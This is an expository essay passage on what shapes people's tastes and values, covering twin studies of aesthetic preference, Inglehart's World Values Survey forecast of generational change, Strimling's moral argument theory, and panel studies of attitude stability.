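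Among the people who remained, stable individual differences accounted for 69% of the variance in ratings of abstract images, 44% for faces and 35% for scenes. These shares include both how generously a person rates pictures in general and how much she likes particular ones. Leder and Hönekopp found similar shares in separate groups of raters, calculated in roughly the same way. Leder's were 60% for abstract paintings and 36% for faces, and Hönekopp's were between 44% and 49% for faces.

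The position of scenes is less certain, because Starr reports a study in which people agreed less about landscapes than about faces. Bignardi's scenes included construction sites, so they probably varied more in general appeal, and Hönekopp's reanalysis shows how much such variation can raise the shared part.

### Liking the same pictures and being equally typical

Bignardi and colleagues first compared which pictures the twins liked by correlating the two twins' ratings within each pair. The correlation averaged 0.64 for identical twins, 0.60 for fraternal twins and 0.54 for pairs of unrelated people of the same sex and similar age.

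Unrelated people's ratings agree at 0.54 because of shared taste. Being identical twins adds 0.10, and being fraternal twins adds 0.06. The doubling rule then attributes 2 × (0.10 − 0.06) = 0.08 to genes, which leaves 0.02 for a shared home. By this rough calculation, which uses figures averaged over three kinds of picture, genes would account for only about a sixth of the 0.46 that unrelated people do not have in common. For faces, the gap between identical and fraternal twins was not statistically significant in the main sample, but it was in the second.

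The researchers then gave each person two scores for each kind of picture. Typicality is the correlation between her ratings and the average ratings of everyone else except her twin. Generosity, which they call evaluation-bias, is simply her average rating. The twin design gave these heritabilities in the main sample:

| Kind of picture | Typicality | Generosity |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract images | 0% | 32% |
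| Scenes | 36% | 26% |
| Faces | 33% | 41% |

Excluding the estimate of zero, genes explained 26% to 41% of the variance. In the second sample, they explained 30% to 32% for scenes and faces.

Genes can influence both scores considerably and still have little effect on which pictures a person likes. Imagine identical twins, Kate and Lucy, who rate four scenes:

| Scene | Everyone's average | Kate | Lucy |
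|---|---|---|---|
| Beach | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Forest | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Classroom | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Building site | 3 | 2 | 4 |

Kate and Lucy are equally typical, since each twin's ratings correlate at 0.71 with the average, and equally generous, since each gives an average rating of 4. But the correlation between their ratings is zero. Kate likes the beach best and Lucy the forest. If every pair of identical twins were like this, and fraternal twins matched less closely on the two scores, both scores would look highly heritable, yet knowing one twin's favourite scene wouldn't help anyone guess the other's.

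The same distinction applies to the earlier studies of faces. Bignardi and colleagues point out that Germine and Sutherland also scored people by how closely their ratings matched the average. Germine's 22%, and the 30% that Bignardi and colleagues cite from Sutherland, are therefore heritabilities of something close to typicality. We can learn little from these figures about why one person is drawn to a particular face.

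The two scores also leave out most of the ways in which people differ. When Bignardi and colleagues looked for the two main patterns of difference in the ratings, the first was almost identical to generosity and the second was fairly closely related to typicality. Together these patterns accounted for 41% to 45% of the variance. The rest is a mixture of noise and individual tastes, such as Kate's liking for the beach.

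Sutherland's twins had also rated the same faces on a task that had nothing to do with beauty, so the researchers could subtract each person's rating habits on that task. The heritabilities of both scores stayed between 27% and 29%, which suggests that the generosity score doesn't only reflect a habit of giving high marks.

The individual percentages are less certain than the table suggests. For typicality in scenes, the estimate of 36% has a 95% interval of 29% to 43%, assuming that a shared home has no effect. Without that assumption, the interval is 4% to 66%.

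The best-fitting model for typicality of taste in abstract images included no genetic effect. It assigned 29% of the variance to common environment and 71% to unique environment. That 29% is unusual, because a shared home rarely has much effect on adults in twin studies. But the full model's interval for the genetic part reached 37%, and the second sample had no abstract images on which to repeat the test. Earlier and much smaller twin studies, which measured how closely people's judgements of paintings and drawings matched those of experts, put heritability at 0% in one case and 67% in the other. These results are too uncertain to rule out a genetic influence on taste in abstract pictures.

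Music shows the same gap between how much people enjoy it and which pieces they like. *Twin modelling reveals partly distinct genetic pathways to music enjoyment*, a Swedish study from 2025, found heritabilities of 42% to 52% for different aspects of music enjoyment. Most of the genetic influence was separate from people's ability to perceive music and from their general sensitivity to rewards. This might help to explain why music means more to Nora than to her neighbour, but it doesn't explain why she chose Brahms.

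### What "environment" covers

In these studies, E, or unique environment, is the variance left after accounting for genes and the shared home. Some of it is measurement error. If typicality scores had a reliability of 0.8, a fifth of their variance would be noise. E is estimated at 64% of the variance for scenes, so 20 of those points would be noise and 44 would have other sources. Bignardi and colleagues found that the actual reliabilities were good to excellent, so error cannot explain all of E.

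Chance in development also counts as environment. Identical twins have different fingerprints, and similar accidents may make their brains slightly different before either has seen a picture. Events that happened to both twins can count too. If Kate and Lucy's parents took them to the same exhibition when they were twelve and it moved only Kate, the effect of the visit belongs to E because it made the twins less alike.

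News reports tended to treat all of this as personal history. Smithsonian Magazine's *What’s Beautiful?* suggested that the remembered face of a childhood girlfriend or boyfriend might have a lifelong effect on whom people find attractive. The University of Aberdeen announced that whom we trust is mostly a product of our individual life experience. Both ideas are plausible, but the basic calculation uses only the twins' scores and whether each pair is identical or fraternal. A large E therefore can't show how much, if at all, childhood sweethearts matter.

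For the same reason, no estimate of E is a model of one person's taste. A model of Kate's taste would have to predict her rating of a fifth scene. Knowing that 64% of the variance in typicality is environmental does not help predict that rating, so her four existing ratings are a better guide.

### Taste as something learned

Explaining a particular taste requires an account of how experience produces it. Several researchers have proposed that people learn what they find beautiful in much the way they learn anything else. Starr describes taste as a space with many dimensions, which in music include tempo, harmony, the player's skill and the listener's emotions. People weight these dimensions differently, and much of the difference comes from what they have heard and seen before.

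A simple learning rule shows how identical twins could end up with different weights:

new value = old value + ½ × (reward − old value)

Suppose Kate and Lucy both start with a value of 0 for dissonant music. Kate first hears it at a party she is enjoying, which gives a reward of +1 and raises her value to 0.5. She keeps listening, and another good evening raises it to 0.75. Lucy first hears it during a migraine, which gives a reward of −1 and lowers her value to −0.5. She then avoids dissonant music, so she never has the good evenings that might have changed her mind. Their different first experiences have led to a lasting difference in values, even though they have the same genes and learn in the same way.

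Genes can still influence what people learn, as Pope and Turner argued about reward systems. The neuroscientist Norberto Grzywacz points to differences in metabolism, sex drive and fear of risk. He also thinks everyone learns some of the same things from nature and society. For example, faces and fruits are symmetrical, and people in many cultures like symmetry.

Starr adds that much of the pleasure of art comes from predicting what will happen next. In one study of pop songs, listeners particularly enjoyed an unexpected chord when they had been confident about what was coming. Researchers often measure surprise as −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the listener gave to the event. If Nora has heard so much Brahms that she gives a particular chord a probability of ½, its surprise is 1 bit. For a neighbour whose different musical past leads him to give it 1/32, the surprise is 5 bits,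 so the two of them experience the same chord differently.

This account fits the broad pattern of the ratings. Everyone sees faces from birth and has some of the same evolved responses to them, but people's experience of abstract painting varies enormously, so taste should be more private for paintings than for faces. So far, the account explains particular likings much less well. Starr describes a model that adds up 13 features of impressionist and abstract works, such as contrast, blurring and whether a human figure is present. Its predictions of viewers' average preferences scored about 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. All viewers' average rating predicted preferences better than the model did.

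## The World Values Survey and the forecast of generational change

An average over many people leaves out whatever is peculiar to Kate or Lucy, but it is a sensible place to start when describing the values of a whole country. The World Values Survey has measured such averages since 1981, on topics such as religion, work, divorce and raising children. Its founder, the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, had already made a forecast about generations that the survey later helped to test.

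### From 200 questions to two dimensions

Research teams run the survey about every five years and have covered more than 120 societies. In each society, they interview a new sample each time, drawn from adults who live in private households, whatever their citizenship or language. Since 2017 the survey has required an effective sample of 1,200 in countries with more than 2 million people and 1,000 in smaller ones. Neighbours tend to resemble each other, so a team that interviews clusters of neighbours must interview more people to reach the same precision. With 1,200 independent answers, the 95% margin of error for a percentage near 50 is about 2.8 points.

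Interviewers ask people, for example, to rate how justifiable divorce is, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). They also show people a list of qualities that children might learn at home and ask them to choose up to five. The questionnaire for the latest wave has over 200 questions, according to Riksbankens Jubileumsfond's *Tracking the Pulse of the People*.

Researchers use factor analysis to reduce the answers to a few dimensions, which are underlying scores that would reproduce the correlations between questions. *Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006* (Inglehart, 2008) describes two dimensions found in societies' average answers. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values and covers religion, respect for authority and national pride. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which include tolerance,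 gender equality and a wish to take part in decisions.

Some questions fit their dimension much better than others. Agreement that men make better political leaders than women correlates at 0.86 with survival values, so the two share 0.86², or 74%, of their variation across societies. The view that you have to be very careful about trusting people correlates at 0.56, so the shared variation is only 31%.

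These figures describe societies, and the same correlations can be much weaker between people. Suppose that 30% of people in one country accept divorce and 30% trust strangers, that both figures are 70% in another country, and that the two answers are unrelated within each country. The country averages are perfectly correlated, but if we pool equal numbers of people from both countries, the correlation is only 0.16. We could infer very little about whether a woman trusts strangers from the fact that she accepts divorce.

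### The forecast of 1971

Inglehart published the forecast in *The Silent Revolution in Europe*. Early in 1970, interviewers had asked about 10,400 people in six countries to choose the two most desirable of four goals:

- maintaining order in the nation
- giving the people more say in important political decisions
- fighting rising prices
- protecting freedom of speech

Inglehart came to call people who chose order and prices "materialists", and people who chose a say in decisions and free speech "post-materialists". About half the sample chose one of these two pairs. Inglehart made people choose because most of them valued all four goals, and he wanted to know which they would put first.

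The forecast combined two hypotheses. The scarcity hypothesis is that people give most attention to their most pressing unmet need. A man lost in the desert thinks about water, but once he has water and food he starts to want other things. The socialisation hypothesis is that people largely keep the priorities they formed before adulthood. Inglehart's extreme example was a miser who grew up poor and keeps hoarding long after becoming rich. Together the hypotheses imply that prosperity changes a country's values only when the children who grew up in it become adults, some 15 or 20 years later.

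In Western Europe, people born after 1945 were the first to have known nothing but rising prosperity. Inglehart therefore expected post-materialists to be rare among everyone older and much more common among the young. He expected the largest gaps between generations in West Germany and Italy, where the economy had grown fastest, and a much smaller one in Britain, which had been rich before the war and had grown slowly since. These were the percentages in 1970:

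| Country | Materialists, 65 and over | Materialists, 16–24 | Post-materialists, 65 and over | Post-materialists, 16–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 44 | 20 | 5 | 29 |
| Belgium | 45 | 19 | 2 | 26 |
| Italy | 54 | 18 | 4 | 28 |
| France | 50 | 21 | 2 | 20 |
| West Germany | 56 | 21 | 2 | 23 |
| Britain | 50 | 25 | 5 | 14 |

The pattern across countries fits the forecast well. The gap between generations, measured as the fall in materialists plus the rise in post-materialists, is 60 points in Italy, 56 in West Germany and 34 in Britain. The sharp break at 1945 is harder to find. From the oldest West Germans to the youngest, the share of post-materialists was 2, 4, 7, 8, 15 and 23%, which looks more like a steady climb. Inglehart had allowed for some smoothing, because a few people change their priorities as adults.

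Inglehart admitted that this evidence was only indirect. People might become more materialist as they get older, in which case the young of 1970 would resemble their grandparents by 2015 and society as a whole would not change.

By 2006 Inglehart could follow the same birth cohorts (people born in the same years) through more than three decades of surveys. They had not become more materialist with age, and most were slightly more post-materialist than at the start. Inflation pushed all of them towards materialism for a while, but they returned to their former level when it passed. In the six countries, materialists had outnumbered post-materialists by four to one in the early 1970s, but by 2006 post-materialists were slightly more numerous. In the United States, a three-to-one majority of materialists had become a two-to-one majority of post-materialists.

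This is an impressive result for a forecast made 35 years earlier from four survey items. But the shift slowed. Europeans born between 1966 and 1985 were no more post-materialist than those born in the twenty years before them, and perhaps slightly less. Inglehart thought this was because most people's real incomes had hardly risen, governments had cut welfare, and many young people could not find work.

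When the sociologist Robert Brym pointed to countries moving the other way, Inglehart replied in a comment on *After Postmaterialism* that the theory predicts the shift only where people's existential security, their sense that they can take survival for granted, is rising. That is a fair reading of the original argument, but it makes the forecast conditional. To predict values in 2050, we would have to predict how secure today's children feel. Researchers also need to measure that feeling separately, because if they infer it from the values themselves, no result could disprove the theory.

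### How much replacement can explain

Cohort replacement changes a population's average because people born earlier die and people born later take their place. Demographers can separate its contribution from changes within the cohorts. If *p* is a cohort's share of the population and *m* its mean answer, then

change in the overall mean = Σ (change in *p* × average *m*) + Σ (average *p* × change in *m*)

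The averages are over the two dates, and Σ is the sum over all cohorts. The first sum is the contribution of replacement, and the second is the contribution of change within cohorts.

Suppose an older cohort averages 2 on some question and a younger one averages 4. The younger cohort grows from 50% to 70% of the population, and the older one shrinks to 30%. Replacement then raises the mean by (−0.2 × 2) + (0.2 × 4) = 0.4, from 3.0 to 3.4, even though nobody has changed their answer.

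If the older cohort also moves, from 2 to 2.5, the mean rises to 3.55. Replacement contributes (−0.2 × 2.25) + (0.2 × 4) = 0.35, and change within the older cohort contributes 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The replacement term is smaller than before because the cohorts have become more alike. If both cohorts averaged 4, it would be zero however many people died. This is why the shift to post-materialism slowed. By 2006 the gap between the oldest and youngest cohorts was less than half what it had been in 1970.

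Generational replacement is the easiest part of value change to predict, because we already know roughly how many of today's 60-year-olds will be alive in twenty years. But it can't account for all of the change. In 1981, 44% of people in five West European countries said that homosexuality was never justifiable, including 75% of those aged 65 or over and 34% of those aged 18 to 24. By 2006 the overall figure was 21%, lower than the figure for even the youngest group in 1981.

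If people who came of age after 1981 made up two-fifths of adults in 2006, the other three-fifths were already adults in 1981. If none of that older group had changed their minds, and no age group had started below 34%, they would have contributed at least 0.6 × 34, or 20.4 points, to the 2006 figure. That leaves almost nothing for the newcomers, and the older group's contribution would have been higher, because many of them came from age groups that started above 34%. Inglehart was right that replacement mattered here, but many people must also have changed their minds.

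### Age, period and cohort

Such figures could reflect three kinds of effect. An age effect comes from growing older, a period effect from events that affect everyone at the time, and a cohort effect from when a person was born. Researchers would like to estimate all three, but a person's birth year is the survey year minus her age, so it adds no information to the other two.

An invented post-materialism score could be explained in two ways. In the first, the score depends only on when a person was born, and equals their year of birth minus 1930. In the second, everyone's score rises by a point each calendar year because of the times and falls by a point for each year of age, while year of birth has no effect.

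| Person | Survey year | Age | First account | Second account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born 1930 | 1970 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Born 1930 | 2000 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Born 1960 | 2000 | 40 | 30 | 30 |

The two accounts agree for every possible person and year. More generally, if the three yearly effects are *a*, *p* and *c*, we can replace them with *a* + *k*, *p* − *k* and *c* + *k* for any number *k* without changing any prediction. More surveys or larger samples don't help.

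The difference matters as soon as conditions change. If the upward trend in the second account stops in 2000, the person born in 1960 falls from 30 to 0 by age 70, but in the first account she stays at 30.

Inglehart saw no evidence at all of an age effect in the cohorts' flat lines. Strictly, the lines show only that the effects of ageing and of the period did not add up to a trend. To rule out an age effect, he needed an assumption, such as that no steady trend was cancelling it out. That is reasonable, because such a trend would have had to offset ageing almost exactly for 36 years. Inglehart also pointed out that young and old hold similar values in poor countries that have seen little growth. If ageing by itself made people materialist, the old should be more materialist than the young there too. The problem affects only steady trends, so researchers can still see that a burst of inflation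 moved every cohort down and then up again.

### Arguments that spread

If many people changed their minds about homosexuality, we need to explain why they mostly moved in the same direction. Pontus Strimling and colleagues looked for an explanation in the arguments people use. According to their moral argument theory, nearly everyone accepts arguments about harm, fairness and liberty, but arguments about loyalty, authority and purity persuade mainly conservatives. An opinion has an "argument advantage" if arguments about harm, fairness and liberty support it better than they support the opposite opinion.

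Suppose half of the population supports an opinion that has such an advantage, and in one year 400 of every 1,000 liberals hear somebody argue about it. About 100 of them will be opponents who hear a supporter, and about 100 will be supporters who hear an opponent. If the supporters' arguments convince 20% of these listeners and the opponents' arguments convince 10%, then 20 people switch to the opinion and 10 switch away. Support among liberals rises from 50% to 51%. Conservatives find both sides equally convincing, so at first they switch in equal numbers. But once support among liberals has risen, conservatives hear the favoured opinion slightly more often, and their support starts to rise too.

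In 2019 Strimling's group tested the theory on decades of American polls. They asked volunteers online which arguments could justify each position, then compared the answers with trends in public opinion. Stockholm University's *new scientific model can predict moral and political development* reported that the test covered 74 issues and that opinions more strongly connected to fairness and harm had spread faster. Support for gay rights grew quickly because the arguments against gay rights rest on authority and purity. Opinion on euthanasia moved more slowly because both sides have strong arguments. *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war* later tested 35 policies and found a correlation of 0.79 between argument advantage and opinion trend.

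These volunteers knew how the story had turned out, though. By the time they judged the arguments for gay rights, most of the change had already happened, and it may have affected which arguments came to mind. The fairer test is a forecast. Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, registered one before the results of the next General Social Survey, a large American poll, were available. They measured an opinion's advantage by subtracting the share of people who ticked an argument against it from the share who ticked the same argument for it, then averaging over the generally accepted arguments. Their forecast was

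logit(future share) = logit(present share) + (α + β × advantage) × time

where the logit of a share *y* is the natural logarithm of *y*/(1 − *y*), which keeps every forecast between 0 and 100%. They estimated α and β from past trends.

The method had done well on old data. Starting from 2010, it would have predicted support for 63 opinions in 2018 with a typical error of 4.5 percentage points, compared with 5.3 for extending past trends and 6.7 for assuming no change. The real forecast, for 60 opinions in 2021, was less successful. Its typical error was 5.4 points, the same as for extending trends, compared with 5.7 for assuming no change. The forecast got the direction of change right for 68% of the opinions but explained only 13% of the variance in how far they moved.

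It was an unlucky year to test a forecast. The pandemic had forced the pollsters to replace interviews at home with an online questionnaire, and the response rate fell from 60% to 17%. The murder of George Floyd and the attack on the Capitol had also just changed what many Americans thought about the police, racism and the free speech of people who advocate a coup. Without the 14 opinions related to these events, the forecast explained 39% of the variance and was right about the direction of change for 76% of the remaining opinions. These figures deserve less weight because Strimling and colleagues had not planned to leave those opinions out, and because anyone forecasting public opinion has to deal with such events. The group has published forecasts up to 2030, which should be a better test of a theory about slow change.

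Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues ran a wider test in *Global directions of change in moral norms* (2025). They used the World Values Survey and two similar projects to estimate how opinion on 33 issues had moved in 94 societies, and asked 965 people in the United States and Greece to judge the arguments. Argument advantage correlated at 0.87 with the trend on ten issues from the values surveys and at 0.54 on fifteen from the third project, the International Social Survey Programme. Across all the data, the correlation was 0.63, so argument advantage accounted for about 40% of the variance between issues.

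The forecast was most clearly wrong about whether legal immigrants should have the same rights as citizens. Support for equal rights fell, even though that position had one of the largest advantages. Strimling and colleagues suggest that rising immigration changed people's worries about its consequences, a factor the theory leaves out. Acceptance of parents beating their children also rose, although the theory predicted it would fall.

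The theory depends on liberals and conservatives responding differently to arguments, which earlier experiments had tested with mixed results. In *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, Jansson and Strimling (2025) gave 375 people arguments on nine issues. The results supported the main assumption, that arguments about harm, fairness and liberty are generally more persuasive, especially to liberals. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) applied the same division of moral concerns to ordinary behaviour.

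Strimling's and Inglehart's accounts are compatible because they mostly concern different terms of the decomposition. Inglehart explains why a new generation starts with different values, and his theory is better at explaining why Sweden differs from Pakistan. Strimling explains why people of every generation change their views afterwards, which better accounts for opinion having moved faster on homosexuality than on abortion. Neither theory can replace the other, and both allow for the effects of unforeseen events.

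### Moving apart

In *World Value Drift*, the economist Robin Hanson discussed an analysis which found that countries' values had become less alike. It covered 40 questions that the World Values Survey asked between 1981 and 2022, with answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries. Many theorists of modernisation had expected values to become more alike, as we might if the same arguments work everywhere and countries are growing richer.

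The researchers put every question on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged the answers in each country, and calculated the standard deviation of these averages in each wave. The standard deviation grew for 27 of the 40 questions. The increase was 141% for whether homosexuality can be justified, 94% for prostitution, 61% for euthanasia, and 42% for whether children should learn obedience. On these questions, average answers had changed a lot in rich Western countries but hardly at all in Asia and Africa.

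Wealth alone doesn't explain the difference. Between 2000 and 2020, income per head rose from about $25,000 to $50,000 in both Canada and Hong Kong. Acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada but only from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half. A simple version of Inglehart's theory doesn't easily explain this, though a defender could answer that the generation raised in the new prosperity had barely grown up. Countries have also become more like their neighbours, so the world is dividing into regions more than into 76 separate cultures.

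Some of the divergence may be temporary, because countries changing at the same rate can move apart before they come together. Strimling and colleagues estimated that the odds of a person accepting homosexuality grew by a factor of 1.9 per decade across the world. If two countries changed at this rate, starting from 10% and 40% acceptance, they would reach 29% and 71% after two decades, and the gap would grow from 30 points to 42. After four decades it would be back to about 31, because the leading country would have few people left to persuade. The actual divergence was fastest in the early waves and then slowed, which fits this pattern. But the Asian and African averages stayed stable, which doesn't fit, so this can't be the whole explanation.

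Hanson called it "mildly good news" that the rest of the world was not following the West. He worries about cultural drift, in which a society's values change without much selection against changes that harm it. If many cultures try different values, one culture's mistake need not become everyone's. But he thought that elites everywhere were probably closer to Western values and that other people tend to follow elites eventually. Since selection between cultures is now weak, he still considered the diversity "way too low".

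A reader replied, "Too low for what outcome?" Hanson does not say how many different cultures would be enough, or what they would need to differ about, and a standard deviation of survey answers can't show either. Strimling's results also count against calling the change "drift" in the genetic sense of random change, because moral opinions have kept moving in fairly consistent directions. Hanson could reply that change in a consistent direction can still be harmful.

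### Whether a question keeps its meaning

All of these findings depend on a question measuring the same thing in Karachi as in Melbourne, and in 2020 as in 1981. The survey's organisers write a master questionnaire in English, and each national team has it translated into every language that at least 15% of the population speaks. A central team checks the translations, but even a faithful translation of "justifiable" may sound more legal in one language and more religious in another.

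Statisticians describe the problem with a simple model:

answer = intercept + slope × value + noise

The slope shows how strongly the answer depends on the value, and the intercept is the answer people give when the value is at zero. We can compare the averages of two countries only if the slope and intercept are the same in both. If politeness leads people in one country to answer half a point higher on everything, they will seem more tolerant than their neighbours even when they are not. Trends within one country are safer, because a bias that stays the same for forty years disappears when we subtract the first average from the last.

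A bias that changes between waves does not cancel out when the waves are compared. In most countries interviewers have always asked the questions face to face, but some countries used postal questionnaires, and several have since moved partly online. People may be more willing to say that they approve of prostitution on an online form than to an interviewer. Sampling has varied too. The rules for the first five waves, as given in the IHSN survey catalogue, allowed some countries to use quota samples, in which interviewers look for set numbers of people of each type instead of drawing names at random.

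Changing circumstances can also change the meaning of a question whose wording stays the same. "Fighting rising prices" is a more urgent goal when prices are rising, so Inglehart's four-item question partly measures inflation. The list omits unemployment, so in a recession with stable prices, a worker who is afraid for her job might pick free speech and count as a post-materialist. Similarly, equal rights for immigrants may mean something different to people in a town where immigrants have recently arrived.

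The question about children lets people pick only five qualities, so obedience can lose support simply because another quality has gained it. In Hong Kong, the share who picked responsibility rose from 19% to 52% in about twenty years, so other qualities must have been picked less often. About 5% of all respondents in the divergence analysis had picked more than five, so interviewers had not always enforced the limit. The researchers got the same results when they left these people out.

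Even so, the large changes are probably real. A shift in the meaning of "never justifiable" could not plausibly halve the share of West Europeans who say it about homosexuality, especially as laws and behaviour changed in the same direction. Small differences between distant countries are much less trustworthy.

### The eighth wave

The newest wave of the World Values Survey began in January 2024 and was planned to run until 2026. The first country in the European Values Study's *Survey 2026* started interviewing in December 2025, with others following through 2026. The two projects have agreed to collect their European data jointly. The European questionnaire adds new sections but keeps the questions that make up the long time series. Researchers now also use respondents' answers to test how well language models predict what people value.

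More waves will improve the averages, but a fresh sample each time can't show which people changed their minds. The Dutch part of the survey is an exception. It includes a panel of people whom researchers interview repeatedly, in 2012, 2020 and 2026, according to *World Value Survey*, a page on the Dutch data collection.

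## The same Americans asked three times

The General Social Survey, which Strimling's group used to test its forecast, usually draws a new sample each time too. Between 2006 and 2014, however, it also included three panels, which started in 2006, 2008 and 2010. In each panel, interviewers asked the same American adults the same questions three times, about two years apart.

A panel can reveal individual changes that cancel out in Inglehart's cohort averages. Two answers are not enough to recognise a lasting change, so the third interview matters. If a man opposes gun permits in 2006 and supports them in 2008, he may have changed his mind, or he may have been thinking of that morning's news. His answer in 2010 helps to show which.

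Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, analysed 183 items from these panels, on subjects including abortion, race, free speech, churchgoing and confidence in banks. Some items, such as owning a gun, are not values but are useful for comparison, because somebody who buys a gun this year will probably still have it in two years.

### Two models and a test

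One item asks how far people agree that having a job need not make a mother's bond with her children any less warm or secure. We can score the replies from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 4 for "strongly agree". Kiley and Vaisey compare two accounts of how a person arrives at her reply each time. In the active updating model,

new answer = last answer + new influences

and in the settled dispositions model,

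new answer = personal baseline + passing influences

Suppose a woman makes friends with a colleague whose children are thriving, and her answer rises from 2 to 4. Under active updating, 4 becomes her new starting point, so the best prediction of her third answer is 4. Her first answer doesn't improve the prediction, because the second already reflects whatever remains of it. Under settled dispositions, the colleague's influence wears off, so the two answers are equally good evidence of her baseline, and the best prediction is their average, 3.

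Kiley and Vaisey combined the two predictions in one equation and let the data choose the weights:

predicted third answer = α + β × (φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer)

If φ is 0.5, both earlier answers count equally, as expected if people have settled baselines. As φ approaches 1, the first answer's weight falls toward zero, which points to lasting change. With φ at 0.6, and leaving α and β aside, the woman's predicted answer is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 2, or 3.2.

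The second parameter, β, measures how consistent people's answers are. If people picked their answers at random, β would be 0 and the best prediction for everyone would be the average answer. If their answers contained hardly any random variation, β would be close to 1. The constant α adjusts the prediction to the general level of the answers.

If dispositions are settled, β equals 2*r*/(1 + *r*), where *r* is the reliability. A reliability of 0.6 gives a β of 0.75. If the average answer to the question is 2.5, the prediction for the woman is about 2.9 instead of 3, because some of her distance from the average is probably luck.

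Two parameters are useful because someone can have the same baseline for forty years and still give erratic answers, if passing influences are strong or she has never thought much about the question.

### Few lasting changes

For most of the 183 items, φ was between 0.5 and 0.6. For 75 of them, about 40%, a model with φ fixed at 0.5 fit the data better than one that estimated φ, after a penalty for the extra parameter. Kiley and Vaisey therefore found no evidence of updating on those 75 items, and only a little on most of the others.

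The item on whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape showed more updating than three-quarters of the items, with a φ of 0.62. Of the 2,259 people who answered all three times, 257 switched between the first interview and the second. If all of them had settled baselines, about half should have kept the new answer at the third interview. Under that model, the order of the answers doesn't affect their probability, so "yes, no, no" is exactly as likely as "no, yes, no". In fact, 147 people kept their new answer, about 18 more than half.

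Kiley and Vaisey take this surplus as the number of people who changed lastingly, which is less than 1% of the sample. The true number is probably about twice as high. If 37 people had changed for good and half of the other 220 had kept their new answer while wavering, the total keeping it would be 147, the number observed. But 37 people are still only 1.6% of the sample. By Kiley and Vaisey's count, less than 1% of people changed lastingly on most items, and no more than 5% did on any item.

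The evidence that young adults change more than older adults was mixed. Of the 108 items with some updating, 14 showed more of it among younger people, and for a few, including trust in other people and whether someone is liberal or conservative, updating disappeared after the age of 30. Eight items showed more updating among older people. One was whether ageing parents should live with their children, a question that people may not seriously consider until their own parents grow old.

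### The exceptions

Gay rights were the clearest exception among moral questions, with all six items showing updating. During these years Barack Obama, other leading Democrats and some Republicans came out in favour of gay marriage, so people heard a great deal about the issue, much of it new. This matches the European surveys, in which acceptance of homosexuality rose by more than generational replacement could explain.

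Opinion on legalising marijuana had also shifted considerably, but Kiley and Vaisey found only weak updating there and concluded that new generations had driven most of the change. We therefore can't tell from a rapid change in public opinion whether individuals are changing their minds.

Changes in public behaviour also tended to last. People who start going to church or to a bar make friends there, who give them a reason to keep going. Switching party was more lasting than moving between liberal and conservative, perhaps because people often have to register a change of party but can change their ideology without telling anyone.

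Answers to a few items changed because the subject of the question had changed. The highest φ was for confidence in the people running the executive branch of the federal government. Almost all the evidence for this came from the 2008–2012 panel, in which Obama replaced George W. Bush between the first and second interviews. φ was 0.95 in that panel but 0.57 in the next, which fell entirely under Obama. Someone who trusted one president and not the other had not necessarily changed any of her values.

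Questions about racial stereotypes were a different kind of exception. People answered them so inconsistently across interviews that Kiley and Vaisey hesitated to call these views either settled or updating.

### How the test could miss change

Errors in people's answers pull φ towards 0.5, so the test can make their opinions look more settled than they are. If everyone's opinion took a small permanent step in a random direction between interviews, and people reported their opinions perfectly, φ would be 1. But if the steps had one-tenth of the variance between people, and each answer also contained an error with half that variance between people, φ would be 0.57, well within the range that Kiley and Vaisey found for most items. Yet over ten years, the steps would add up to changes with a standard deviation about 0.7 times the original standard deviation between people.

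The test also misses any change that everybody shares. If every American had moved one point up the scale between 2006 and 2008 and stayed there, α would have absorbed the whole shift and φ would still have been 0.5.

*A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley 2021) dealt with part of this problem by using all the answers, not only the third. If changes last, answers from neighbouring interviews should resemble each other more than the first resembles the third. If people only fluctuate around a baseline, all three pairs should be about equally similar. Vaisey and Kiley treated the three panels separately and fitted several versions of each model to 536 combinations of item and panel.

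A settled model fitted better in 71% of these cases and an updating model in 16%, while the rest did not clearly favour either. Of the 176 items in all three panels, 69 favoured the settled model every time. Only three favoured updating every time, and all three were about behaviour: reading a newspaper, having a gun at home and going to a bar. One sentence in the paper's discussion mistakenly assigns the 69 items to active updating, but the results are clear.

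Vaisey and Kiley also tried a much stricter model, in which each person had a fixed baseline and the average answer never changed. It fitted 83% of the cases acceptably, so large shifts shared by everyone must have been uncommon, at least over four years.

The results for any single item are less dependable. For 58 of the 176 items, data from one panel supported the settled model and data from another supported updating. Some of these differences, such as those in views on government spending, probably reflect events that only one panel lived through. Others may depend on a handful of respondents. Views on marijuana showed updating in at least one panel, which slightly weakens the earlier contrast with gay marriage.

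### Longer panels

A longer panel should better separate small permanent changes from passing influences, because only the permanent changes add up over the years. In *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, Lersch (2023) analysed 428 measures from six long-running panels in Australia, Britain, Germany, Switzerland and the United States. The series covered between three and 36 years.

Lersch added a third model, in which each person starts at her own level and changes at her own constant rate. A woman whose support for traditional gender roles falls by a tenth of a point each year would fit this model much better than the settled model, because she never returns to a baseline.

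This third model fitted best for 297 of the 428 measures, and the settled model for 112. The original updating model did not fit best for any. Lersch concluded that people keep changing in lasting ways throughout their lives, and that how they change depends partly on what has happened to them before.

The changes were small compared with the stable differences between people, so this result is less damaging to Kiley and Vaisey than it sounds. In *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues report an average change of about 0.07 standard deviations over ten years. With a reliability of 0.6, the error in a single answer is about nine times as large.

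Edelmann and colleagues argue that researchers had been asking the wrong question. With enough people and enough years, almost any item will show some lasting change, so it is more useful to measure how much. They combined the data from both sides of the dispute, 609 items in all, and divided the variance in the answers to each item into three parts: stable differences between people, lasting change within people, and everything else, including error and short-lived moods. Their measure, ω, leaves out the third part:

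ω = lasting change / (lasting change + stable differences)

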